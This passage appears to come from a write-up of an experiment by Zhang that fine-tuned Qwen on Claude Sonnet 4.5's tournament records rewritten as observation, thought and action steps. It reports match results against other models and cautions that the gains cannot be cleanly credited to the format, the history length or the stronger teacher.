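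The training data came from Claude Sonnet 4.5's tournaments. Claude rewrote each step as an observation about earlier results, a thought about what to do, and a description of the action, leaving the original command unchanged. Zhang then fine-tuned Qwen on up to 430 of these records.

| Opponent of the fine-tuned model | Rounds won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before fine-tuning | 9 | 3 | 1 |
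| Qwen3 Coder Plus | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

These counts leave out rounds in which all 1,000 simulations had the same outcome, usually because a program was broken, so they reflect strategy more than reliability. The fine-tuned model did check feedback more often, with checks of earlier results rising from 1 percent to 22 percent of its commands, compared with 32 percent for Claude.

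The gain depended heavily on how the model was trained. Versions given two or eight turns of history at a time each won one round against the original model and lost twelve, while a version given four turns won six and lost two. The final model was given six turns but was also trained on almost three times as many records, so its success can't be credited to the length of the history alone.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of writing out observations and thoughts. The ordinary imitation models whose scores Zhang reports learned from Qwen's own games or from weaker teachers than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another version learned from the records of five models, including Claude, with more weight on records in which the model checked its changes. It won three rounds against the original model and lost six, but it differed in its teachers and weighting as well as its format. Ordinary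 imitation of Claude also produced broken programs, but without match results for that version, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the format and how much from having a better teacher.
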